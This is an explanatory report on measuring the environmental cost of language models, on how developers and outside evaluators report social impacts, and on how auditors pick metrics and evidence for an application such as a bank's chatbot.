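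Idle energy is a small share of Google's energy use per answer because its machines are busy, but it can make up most of a small operator's. If a company's server draws 1 kW around the clock and answers 1,000 questions a day, it uses 24 Wh per answer, 100 times Google's figure, even if the model is very efficient.

Reported carbon emissions also depend on how a company accounts for the clean electricity it buys. Google's grid electricity caused average emissions of 345 g per kWh in 2024, but only 94 g after the company deducted its clean-energy purchases. The electricity for the median prompt therefore emits 0.08 g by the location-based method, which ignores those purchases, and 0.02 g by the market-based method, which deducts them. Google's headline figure of 0.03 g uses the market-based method and adds about 0.01 g, mainly for making the hardware.

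Market-based accounting lowers a company's reported emissions when the company pays for clean power. This is reasonable in a report on the company but a poor way to compare models, because a developer could cut its reported emissions by nearly three-quarters without making its model any more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues publish both the market-based and location-based rates, so readers can convert the result.

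Estimates for making the hardware are weak everywhere, because chip manufacturers don't disclose their emissions.

The main choice in measuring water use is whether to include power stations, many of which evaporate water. Google counts only the water that cools its data centres, which comes to 0.26 mL per prompt. Olmo 3's data centre recirculates its cooling water, so the project's water use would be zero by Google's method. Morrison and colleagues also count the water used by power stations, which brings the total to nearly 15.9 million litres. They conclude that policies to save water should focus on cooling systems and power generation rather than AI workloads.

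*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a US average of 3.142 litres of water per kWh for power generation. Applying that average to Google's prompt would add about 0.75 mL and bring the total to roughly 1 mL, which is four times the published figure but still a tiny amount of water.

The length of the answer can matter more than any of these choices. AI Energy Score, a rating project, measured 18 Wh per 1,000 ordinary text queries for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. The same model used 12,791 Wh, about 700 times as much, on a second set of queries that was apparently a reasoning test.

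A median doesn't show how much energy these answers use. If 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and 10 use 20 Wh each, the median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 2.18 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme prompts would pull the mean away from typical use. That makes sense for a user who wants to know about one question, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts could badly underestimate Google's total.

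### Metering open models

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on known hardware and measure the electricity it uses. AI Energy Score gives each model 1,000 queries per task on Nvidia H100 chips, repeats the test ten times and reports the average energy in watt-hours. It counts only the chips' energy and sends one query at a time.

These rules make the results easy to compare but unrealistic. Commercial services process many queries together (batching), which uses less energy per answer. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) is meant to reproduce such conditions. It tests a model with different chips and batch sizes, then finds the setup that uses the least energy while responding within a time limit set by the user. Elsworth and colleagues report that published measurements for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, range from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per prompt.

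AI Energy Score converts its energy measurements into ratings of one to five stars, which are less reliable than the watt-hours. Its leaderboard gives three stars to Llama 3.1 8B, which used 17.4 Wh per 1,000 queries, but five stars to SmolLM3-3B, which used 18.4 Wh. Llama was tested in February 2025 and SmolLM3 in December. Under its rules, the project should recalibrate old ratings at every update, but these two ratings are clearly not on the same scale.

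Developers of closed models can take part by running the test themselves and submitting the logs. Salesforce's *AI Energy Score establishes a clear and trusted benchmark* announced ratings for 166 models and said Salesforce would be the first developer to disclose results for its proprietary models.

The newest major release is version 3.0 of the ML.ENERGY leaderboard, from February 2026. It adds reasoning tasks, newer chips and open models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026). The project's tools are open-source, so developers can also measure models that are not on the leaderboard (University of Michigan, *AI energy use*, 2026).

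### Developers' own accounts

Only the company that runs a closed model can measure its consumption in real use. Of the published accounts, Google's study gives the most detailed description of what was counted. Its energy figure fell from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh when Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

The study also reports that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year, mostly because of changes to the models. A figure from May 2025 may therefore be a poor estimate of Gemini's energy use per prompt in December 2026. The analysis excludes training, users' devices and the internet connection, and outsiders can't repeat it without Google's internal records.

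Mistral, a French developer, used a broader method called life-cycle analysis, which covers making the servers as well as running them. The consultancy Carbone 4 did the analysis for Mistral with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, according to its *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025). Two other consultancies reviewed the work. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 1.14 g of carbon and 45 mL of water for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat.

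Those figures are 38 times Google's for carbon and more than 170 times Google's for water. Mistral uses location-based emissions and includes impacts further up the supply chain, so these ratios don't show how much cleaner Gemini is. With location-based emissions for Google too, the carbon gap would shrink to about 12 times. Differences in model size and answer length could explain some of the rest. Elsworth and colleagues describe their water figure as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, including Mistral's, but that comparison is misleading because Google counts only the water used for cooling.

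Mistral AI reports totals of 20,400 tonnes of carbon and 281 million litres of water for Mistral Large 2. It is unclear what these totals cover, because the company labels them the footprint of training but also describes them as the impact "after 18 months of usage". The announcement gives no energy figure, so readers can't tell how much of the carbon total is due to the model's efficiency and how much to the cleanliness of the electricity.

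### Outside estimates of closed models

If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders have to infer energy use from what they can observe. Jegham and colleagues did this for 30 models, using the speed of their responses:

energy = response time × the request's share of server power × overhead factor

Suppose a model pauses for half a second and then writes 300 tokens at 100 per second, so the response takes 3.5 seconds. If the request's share of server power is 0.6 kW and the overhead factor is 1.12, the estimate is

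(3.5 ÷ 3,600) × 0.6 × 1.12 = 0.00065 kWh, or 0.65 Wh

The response time can be measured, but the share of server power is mostly an assumption. Jegham and colleagues assume that each server handles eight requests at once but consider 4 to 16 plausible. The estimate in the example doubles to 1.3 Wh with 4 requests and halves to about 0.33 Wh with 16. They also have to guess which chips a company uses. Because GPT-4o mini responded more slowly than the larger GPT-4o, they concluded that OpenAI ran it on older hardware.

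Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that response times depend partly on software and on how long a request waits in a queue. Energy estimates based on response times could therefore make a busy service look wasteful when its users are only waiting.

Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short GPT-4o query uses 0.42 Wh and a long query to OpenAI's o3 uses more than 33 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues cite the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt and a figure of 0.34 Wh from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman's figure is close to Epoch AI's and to the one for a short GPT-4o query, but it is weak confirmation of them because he did not explain what it includes.

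The table compares the main figures. They describe different models, prompts and years, so it cannot serve as a ranking.

| Source | Figure for one answer | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 Wh | AI chips only, one query at a time |
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | 0.24 Wh; 0.03 g; 0.26 mL | Whole server, idle machines and overhead; purchased clean power; cooling water only |
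| Mistral AI, Le Chat | 1.14 g; 45 mL | Whole life cycle, including hardware; grid electricity |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | Estimated server power and overhead, without idle machines |

### Standards and the law

There is still no standard method for measuring the environmental cost of language models, so *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) advises caution in comparing training footprints. Mistral followed general standards for life-cycle analysis and a French method for "frugal AI", but had to approximate the impact of making the chips.

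Guldimann and colleagues explain that Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the computing resources used for training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The Act doesn't settle how to measure this consumption, and the annex doesn't specify whether it means training, use or both. The annex also doesn't mention carbon or water. Open models without systemic risk are exempt.

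Developers must give this documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it, so the requirement alone will not reverse the decline in public environmental reporting. Article 40 calls for standards on saving energy and other resources, and Article 95 calls for voluntary codes of conduct that cover environmental impact.

### Why test suites leave it out

The main obstacle to measuring the environmental cost of LLMs is missing data. A lack of formulas can't explain why Fraunhofer counted no environmental metrics for monitoring LLMs. Liang and colleagues left energy per request out of HELM because companies had not disclosed the hardware that served the requests. COMPL-AI had the formulas and the form but produced no environmental score for any of its 12 models.

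Carbon and water figures reflect how a model is deployed more than the model itself. Jegham and colleagues assume emissions of 0.35 kg per kWh for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers and 0.6 kg for DeepSeek's models in China. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and run it elsewhere, so its emissions could fall by about 40% without any change to the model. Liang and colleagues similarly rejected raw response time as a way to compare models, because differences in how companies serve them are not "fundamental" to the models.

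Energy use and carbon emissions both depend on how a model is deployed. This is a good reason to leave carbon figures off a model leaderboard, but a weaker reason to ignore energy. Liang and colleagues themselves estimated how fast models would run on identical hardware, and noted that they could derive energy use from the result. AI Energy Score does much the same, but measures energy directly. Evaluators already test safety, even though it also depends on deployment, since a company can add or remove filters.

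### Whether it belongs in trustworthiness

The case against including environmental cost is that it doesn't affect whether an answer is correct or safe. A doctor who asks about a drug interaction gets the same answer whether the data centre runs on coal or wind. If environmental cost were averaged with other measures, a model that gives dangerous advice could also score higher because it runs on clean electricity.

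Some improvements in quality require more energy. In Olmo 3, the energy-intensive final stage of training raised scores for following instructions by 8 to 13 points. Meanwhile, distilgpt2, a tiny early model that would be useless as a chatbot, has a five-star rating from AI Energy Score. Dividing energy use by the share of correct answers would help account for quality. A model that uses 0.2 Wh per answer and is right 40% of the time uses 0.5 Wh per correct answer, while one that uses 0.3 Wh per answer and is right 90% of the time uses only 0.33 Wh.

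The case for including environmental cost is that trustworthiness already covers harm to people who never use the system. All five lists of dimensions include safety, partly because a chatbot could help someone attack others. People who live near a power station or share a river with a data centre are also third parties, and it would be inconsistent to exclude them just because the harm doesn't come from the text. A practical argument is that, as Mistral AI points out, companies can't choose between models on environmental grounds or meet their own reporting duties without figures for energy, carbon and water.

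The argument about third parties is convincing for a regulator or a large buyer, whose decisions affect total energy use. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. Evaluators can serve both groups by reporting energy use in kWh, stating what the measurement includes, and leaving it out of any overall trustworthiness score.

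## What developers and outsiders report, from a study of 434 sources

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers and outsiders publish about foundation models on topics such as energy use, bias and privacy. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 are third-party evaluations, done by someone other than the developer. Another 17 are first-party, and in 20 a developer tested both its own models and other companies'.

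The study covers seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label training data and moderate content. It doesn't cover robustness, security or factual accuracy, so it can't show how often developers report on those.

### How the researchers scored a report

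Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A developer that only says it checks its model for bias gets 1. If it publishes a result on a benchmark such as BBQ, it gets 2, or 3 if it also explains the method well enough for readers to interpret the result. For environmental and financial cost, a developer can get 1 for technical details that a reader could use to estimate the cost, such as chip type and training time.

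Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. In a sample of 390 scores, two people working independently gave the same score 85% of the time and differed by more than one point 4% of the time.

The scores measure how detailed a report is, not whether the evaluation was sound. A developer could earn a 3 for a fully documented test that measures the wrong thing. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit but also describe outside evaluations as "more rigorous", which their scores can't establish.

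### The gap between developers and outsiders

First-party evaluations score 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64. These averages exaggerate the gap, because a developer's release report gets a 0 for every subject it omits, while outsiders seem to be scored only on the subjects they chose to evaluate. If a developer and a university each published one excellent bias test and nothing else, the university would average 3 and the developer would average 0.43, which is 3 divided by the seven subjects.

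Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7. So developers give less detail than outsiders, but the larger problem is that they leave out two-thirds of the subjects. Some of the remaining gap is probably because the outside papers had all passed peer review, which normally requires a description of the method, whereas the developers' documents included blog posts and press releases.

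The next table combines the study's quarterly averages with its counts of omitted subjects. An outside evaluation here is one source's result for one model, so a paper that tests ten models counts as ten evaluations.

| Subject | Release reports that cover it | Average detail, all release reports | Average detail, reports that cover it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 | 1,388 |
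| Financial cost | 46% | 0.54 | 1.2 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.66 | 1.6 | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 0.72 | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.70 | 2.1 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.28 | 1.6 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0 |

Developers and outsiders both give sensitive content the most attention, and it accounts for about half of all outside evaluations. People interviewed for the study explained that companies worry that toxic text from a model will hurt their reputation, and that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most other subjects.

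Data and moderation labour appears in only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%). On the other six subjects, developers give less detail than outsiders in a statistical model that adjusts for country, sector and year. Reuel and colleagues extend this finding to all seven subjects, but there are no outside evaluations of labour to compare with the developers' reports.

In release reports alone, academic developers average 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56, and government organisations 0.36. The overall first-party average matches the academic figure only by coincidence, because it also includes developers' later reports, which tend to be more detailed. The average for all release reports is about 0.56. There were only eight academic releases, so their lead over companies is weak evidence that universities report better.

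Differences between companies are much larger. Google averages 1.30 and Meta 1.18, while OpenAI averages 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. All three of xAI's releases score 0 on every subject.

### Changes over time

The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. But the earlier figure covers four models and the later one eleven, so single quarters are unreliable. Grouping them by year gives a steadier picture:

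| Year | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The decline in environmental reporting is still clear. Reuel and colleagues place it after the third quarter of 2023, but most of the fall in the release reports came earlier, and there was another drop in 2025.

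The evidence on bias is more mixed. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. This rise doesn't show a recovery, because the third quarter included only eleven models, and four very detailed reports would be enough to produce that average. The yearly figures don't show a continuing decline either, since 2024 and 2025 are almost the same.

As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, newcomers with poor reporting can pull down the average, so it helps to compare releases from the same company. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but described them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

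The time series leaves out anything a developer published after release. For example, environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six months to a year and a half later, and OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 after a year and a half. Such results are useful to researchers but come too late for a company that has already chosen a model.

### Why developers leave subjects out

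Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people and concluded that gaps on privacy and labour exist because good methods are missing, while gaps on environmental impact exist because developers give the subject low priority.

Developers used to publish figures on environmental cost, and the calculation has not become harder, so company incentives are a convincing explanation for why they no longer do. An interviewee from a for-profit company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Developers that rent computing power also face a practical obstacle, because some providers won't reveal where their data centres are. A developer may therefore know its energy use but not which grid's emissions to apply.

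A lack of methods is a weaker explanation for the gap in privacy reporting. Designing a good test takes a lot of time, one interviewee said, and there is no agreed way to measure everything a model has memorised. But outsiders produced 162 privacy evaluations, usually without the training data that would have made the work easier. Developers have that data, so the lack of a perfect method can't fully explain why 83% of release reports omit privacy.

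A lack of methods is an even weaker explanation for the gaps in reporting on labour. The psychological harm from reading violent material all day is hard to measure, but a developer doesn't need a benchmark to publish how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay. The researchers also list several standards for assessing working conditions, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. The low priority given to labour probably matters at least as much as missing methods.

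Bias seems to be both hard to test for and downplayed. An academic interviewee said that it depends heavily on context and lacks suitable tests. Someone who designs models at a US company said that bias gets reasonable consideration but that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay".

The interviews can't show how much each cause matters. Three of the ten interviewees worked at universities or a civil-society organisation rather than at companies or non-profits that build or evaluate models. Seven of the ten were based in the United States and none in China. Under the interview guide, interviewers were also supposed to show people charts of the trends before asking for explanations. The answers are therefore informed opinions about an industry-wide pattern, and don't show why a particular company stopped reporting.

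### What outsiders can't find out

Outsiders can test a released model for bias, harmful content and unequal performance without the developer's help. For other subjects, they need information that only the developer or its suppliers have:

| Subject | What outsiders can study | What they need from the developer or its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Whether the model reveals personal data | Which personal data it was trained on |
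| Environmental cost | Energy use of a model they can run themselves | Hardware, training time, location and failed runs |
| Financial cost | The price of completing a task | Spending on computing, data and staff |
| Labour | Conditions of workers they can find and interview | Number of workers, countries, tasks and pay |

Third-party evaluations of financial cost score about 1 for detail on average, far below the average for all third-party evaluations. Cost is also hard to infer from price, since a company may sell access to a model at a loss.

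Sometimes neither developers nor outsiders cover a subject. Reuel and colleagues found 101 outside evaluations of sensitive content in Anthropic's models but none of the models' environmental cost, and Anthropic's nine release reports also scored 0 on that subject. Outsiders concentrate on popular models, mostly American, followed by Chinese. The study found only one outside evaluation of Ant Group's model.

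People outside the companies do study labour, even though its count is zero. The researchers cite work on the psychological effects of content moderation, but that work examines the job rather than a particular model. A newspaper investigation into a labelling contractor wouldn't have counted either, because the search for outside sources covered peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards.

Outsiders have limited access even on subjects they can test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most have not had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge the safeguards inside a company. It therefore proposes placing evaluators within companies.

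The evidence a buyer finds also depends on where the buyer looks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's tests and safeguards. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves and had funded some of the outside evaluators. By contrast, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of 134,652 benchmark results, lists 92% as third-party. The collection draws partly on public leaderboards, which test many models that never had a detailed system card.

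Even when there are more outside results, few can be used to check the developers' own. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an earlier version of the collection, 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. For 180 pairings, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, and the developers' entries contained none. Some settings may be missing because the collection's software failed to capture them, but readers would still have little information to explain why two scores differed.

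### Benchmark results in recent system cards

Stanford HAI looked at which benchmark results developers report for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all report results on shared tests of capability, such as science questions and programming tasks. For nine responsible-AI benchmarks, most of the possible results are missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has reported results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 has one on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

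A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its model. Stanford HAI points out that companies run internal tests but rarely publish benchmark results that outsiders can compare. The nine benchmarks mostly concern security, harmful content, manipulation, factual accuracy and bias. None measures environmental impact or labour, so even a full set of results wouldn't cover either.

A newer document shows that counting named benchmarks can miss a lot of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes BBQ and a test of political even-handedness. Its cyber capabilities section uses ExploitBench and three other tests instead of Cybench, the cyber benchmark on Stanford HAI's list. The card also covers child safety, self-harm, prompt injection and hallucination. Anthropic also reports bias and integrity tests for Claude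 Sonnet 5, so its reporting still covers bias.

These cards are weak evidence about the rest of the industry because Anthropic already reported more of the nine benchmarks than its competitors did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra begins with the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. That opening shows what OpenAI considered most important about the launch, but not whether the company tested the model for bias.

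Anthropic's September card has gaps similar to those in the older release reports. Its contents list has no section on environmental impact or privacy, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. In a paragraph on crowd workers, the company commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, but it gives no wages, countries or number of workers. Under the scoring rules that Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues used, a general commitment like this would probably get a 0.

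## How auditors choose and use the metrics

Developers' reports often contain nothing on privacy, energy or labour. An auditor assessing one of these subjects must run a test, read internal documents or question the people responsible. The method that will work depends on whether the audit concerns a company, a model or a product.

### Audits of a developer, a model and an application

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three separate audits. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product that uses the model.

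| Audit | Metrics | Other evidence | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Hardly any | Development records, risk procedures, a map of who is responsible for what | Staff, documents and training data |
| Model | Benchmark scores for performance, robustness and truthfulness; exposure, for memorised data | Review of the training data | The model's parameters and training data |
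| Application | Toxicity and stereotype scores; results from monitoring | Legal review, interviews with users | Often only the ability to send queries |

To measure exposure, a tester hides a random code in the training data and, after training, ranks all possible codes by how probable the model finds them:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the hidden code)

With a million possible codes, exposure is about 20 if the hidden code ranks first and 1 if it ranks 500,000th. A company that rents a finished model can't use this metric because it can't hide a code in the training data.

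Governance audits use few metrics because no score can show whether anyone at a company has the authority to stop a release. These audits are a form of process testing. According to the Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, process testing assumes that good processes lead to good applications. This assumption is plausible, but a company could keep excellent records of a model that gives bad advice.

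Mökander and colleagues leave toxic language and discrimination mainly to application audits, because both depend on context. An insult may be acceptable in a crime novel but not in a chat with a bank. They also want auditors to use one another's results. If a model audit finds that a model writes poor Turkish, for example, the auditor of a bank's chatbot should check how well it serves Turkish-speaking customers.

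They concede that model audits have a problem with construct validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. TruthfulQA, their example of a truthfulness metric, illustrates the problem because its scores largely follow a model's general ability.

### Fraunhofer's procedure, step by step

The AI Assessment Catalog by Poretschkin and colleagues is mainly a guide to auditing applications. Suppose a bank wants to audit its customer-service chatbot. The chatbot runs on a commercial model that the bank rents, looks up answers in the bank's documents and can freeze a lost card, but it doesn't decide on loans. The audit would have six steps:

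1. **Describe the use.** The bank writes a short profile of the chatbot's task, inputs, outputs and components. The profile also explains how far people supervise the chatbot, whether it learns while in use and where the bank should not use it.
2. **Rate the risk.** For each of the catalogue's six dimensions, the bank rates the damage a failure could cause as low, medium or high, and gives reasons. Dimensions with a low rating need no further work.
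3. **Set objectives.** The bank divides each remaining dimension into risk areas and states how much risk would be acceptable in each. Reliability has five areas, including ordinary questions, disturbed inputs and questions the chatbot should not try to answer.
4. **Choose criteria.** Where possible, the bank picks a metric and a target range, and justifies both. Otherwise it writes a qualitative criterion.
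5. **Gather evidence.** This may be a document, a test report or the description of a process. It can concern the data, the model, the surrounding software or daily operation.
6. **Judge the remaining risk.** The auditor does this for each risk area, then for each dimension, and finally for the chatbot as a whole.

Fairness would probably get a medium rating, because the chatbot handles messages from individuals but doesn't greatly affect their rights. If the bank let it approve loans, the rating would be high. Reliability can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if errors didn't matter at all, a program that produced random outputs would do just as well.

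An auditor can rely on the bank's documents and check whether they are plausible and complete, or run independent tests. Poretschkin and colleagues say that independent tests give more assurance. They also cost more, so an auditor might reserve them for dimensions with a high rating.

Fairness shows how much judgement the fourth step requires. The bank has to identify groups that the chatbot might disadvantage, then decide which differences in treatment are unacceptable, before it chooses a metric. The catalogue lists more than a dozen definitions of fairness, but few suit a chatbot that makes no decisions about people. The bank may use another metric if it explains why. For example, it could compare how often the chatbot answers correctly for fluent writers and for people still learning the language.

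Suppose the bank allows a gap of 5 percentage points. In a test with 200 questions from each group, the chatbot answers 96% correctly for fluent writers and 88% for learners. The gap is 8 points, but with so few questions its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. The auditor can conclude that the chatbot is less accurate for learners, but not that the true gap exceeds the limit. With 1,000 questions from each group, the same percentages would give an interval of roughly 6 to 10 points, entirely above the limit.

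Even then, the chatbot would not automatically fail. The auditor records the discrepancy and considers it again when judging the whole dimension. The bank might reduce the remaining risk by passing unclear messages to its staff.

In the last step, auditors also have to weigh conflicts between dimensions. Deleting conversations after a week, for example, protects customers' privacy but makes it harder to investigate a complaint that arrives a month later. There is no formula for weighing privacy against traceability, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests measuring how often auditors agree given the same evidence, which would at least show how large this problem is.

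### Who sets the limit

Poretschkin and colleagues set no minimum scores, because a limit that suits one application may be too strict or too lax for another. They cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends a BLEU score of at least 35 out of 100 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Most uses of a language model have no such recommendation, so the bank and its auditor have to justify a limit of their own. They should agree on it before the test so that the bank can't choose a limit its chatbot has already met.

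The number of test questions matters as much as the limit. Suppose the bank requires that at most 1% of answers about fees are wrong. If the auditor asks 300 questions and finds no errors, that is fairly good evidence of a pass, since a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would do so well only 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

Two errors in 300 would also be below 1%, but this is weaker evidence, because a chatbot with a true error rate of 2%, twice the limit, would make two or fewer errors in about 6% of such tests.

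### When there is no metric

Some audit questions, such as who may switch off the chatbot at night, have no useful metric. For these, the auditor has to use documents, interviews and checks of how a process works. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. It also includes a "maturity matrix", which an assessor uses to compare the organisation's practices and results with best practice.

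Kim and colleagues call this assurance rather than auditing. They use "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually done after release and focused on what is wrong, and "assurance" for a broader review that also covers processes and helps the organisation improve. Other researchers, including Mökander and colleagues, use "audit" for both.

Kim and colleagues tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. It found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But two systems and six opinions aren't enough to show that organisations with better scores build better systems, and Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown this.

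An interview is stronger evidence if the auditor checks the answers. If a manager says that staff can shut down the chatbot within five minutes, the auditor can ask for the record of the last drill or watch a new one. The auditor can then record a pass or a fail without using a standard metric.

### The bank's chatbot under the eleven OECD objectives

The table gives one reasonable choice of evidence for each OECD objective, using metrics listed by Helmer and colleagues where those metrics suit the chatbot.

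| Objective | Metric or other evidence | Who holds it | Can it support a pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Share of test questions answered correctly | Bank | Yes, with a limit agreed beforehand |
| Robustness | The same test with typing errors and new wording; faithfulness to the bank's documents | Bank | Yes, for the changes tested |
| Safety | Share of harmful replies; AILuminate grade of the underlying model | Bank; MLCommons | Yes for the bank's test; the grade is only background |
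| Digital security | Attack success rate for prompt injection; record of software flaws | Bank and its security testers | Fail: yes. Pass: only for the attacks tried |
| Privacy | Attempts to obtain another customer's data; tests for memorised data | Bank; developer for the training data | Fail: yes. Pass: only for the attempts made |
| Fairness | Gap in correct answers between groups of customers | Bank | Yes, if the bank can justify the limit |
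| Transparency | Notice that the customer is talking to an AI | Bank | Yes |
| Explainability | Link from each answer to the document behind it | Bank | Yes for the link; no for the model's reasoning |
| Human agency and control | Share of customers who ask for a person and reach one; shutdown drill | Bank | Yes |
| Data governance and traceability | Version records for the bank's documents; public summary of training data | Bank; developer | Yes for the bank's documents; rarely for the training data |
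| Environmental sustainability | Energy per answer | Developer or cloud provider | Only if they disclose it and the bank sets a limit |

A bank that wants the developer's evidence should ask for it before signing a contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

Auditors can justify a fail more easily than a pass. One reply that reveals another customer's balance is enough to fail a chatbot on privacy, but even after a thousand unsuccessful attempts to get such a reply, a different attempt might work.

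For explainability, Helmer and colleagues list methods that are more technical than a link to a document. LIME changes parts of an input and observes which changes affect the output, so an auditor only needs to send queries. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces an output back through the model's layers, which the bank can't do with a model it rents. Either method might show which words in a question influenced the answer, but there is no obvious score at which a chatbot becomes explainable enough.

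Unlike the Fraunhofer catalogue, the OECD's list requires an auditor to ask about energy. Even if the auditor can only report that the developer has supplied no figure, that finding is useful to a bank choosing between developers.

### What standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to assess its AI risks, decide what to measure and how, review the results and correct problems. It doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a minimum score. Kim and colleagues group it with guidance that organisations mainly use internally, but outside bodies can also certify that an organisation meets the standard. A later standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies.

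A certificate would therefore show that the bank has a system for choosing metrics and acting on them, not that its chatbot gives correct answers. It could help an auditor assess the bank's governance, but the auditor would still have to test the chatbot.

Some technical catalogues also don't set limits. Poretschkin and colleagues describe one from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that covers the robustness, performance and bias of cloud AI services. The catalogue doesn't specify what a service must achieve in these areas or how to check a particular system.

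The EU's AI Act also leaves the choice of metrics open. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to define metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. Article 15 requires developers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Neither article names a metric. The bank's chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, since it doesn't assess anyone's credit, but the bank could follow the same rules voluntarily.

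The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the Act's high-risk requirements, on subjects such as risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These standards may well prescribe how to select, justify and document a metric. They seem much less likely to set a single pass mark, because they have to work for both software that scores exams and software that sorts job applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that traditional standards take years to update, while AI can change within months.

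### What auditors do in practice

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They count any resource that helps with an audit as a tool, so their collection includes guidelines as well as software. They sorted the tools by stage of the audit, from discovering harms to campaigning for change.

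Auditors had plenty of tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results and getting companies to act on them. They often adapted existing tools or built their own. They had trouble finding suitable tools, obtaining good data that nobody had tampered with, and applying consistent methods.

More metrics alone would therefore not solve auditors' problems. A fairness metric is of little use to an auditor who can't get the data to calculate it or can't persuade anyone to respond to the result. An earlier survey of 152 practitioners, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, found that 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

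The study covers mostly Western, English-language tools, and 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America. It also includes only tools collected by September 2023, before most of the LLM benchmarks and monitoring metrics now in use existed.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot offers newer evidence, and it covered only applications that use language models or similar models. A government agency and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The organisations came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outside users.

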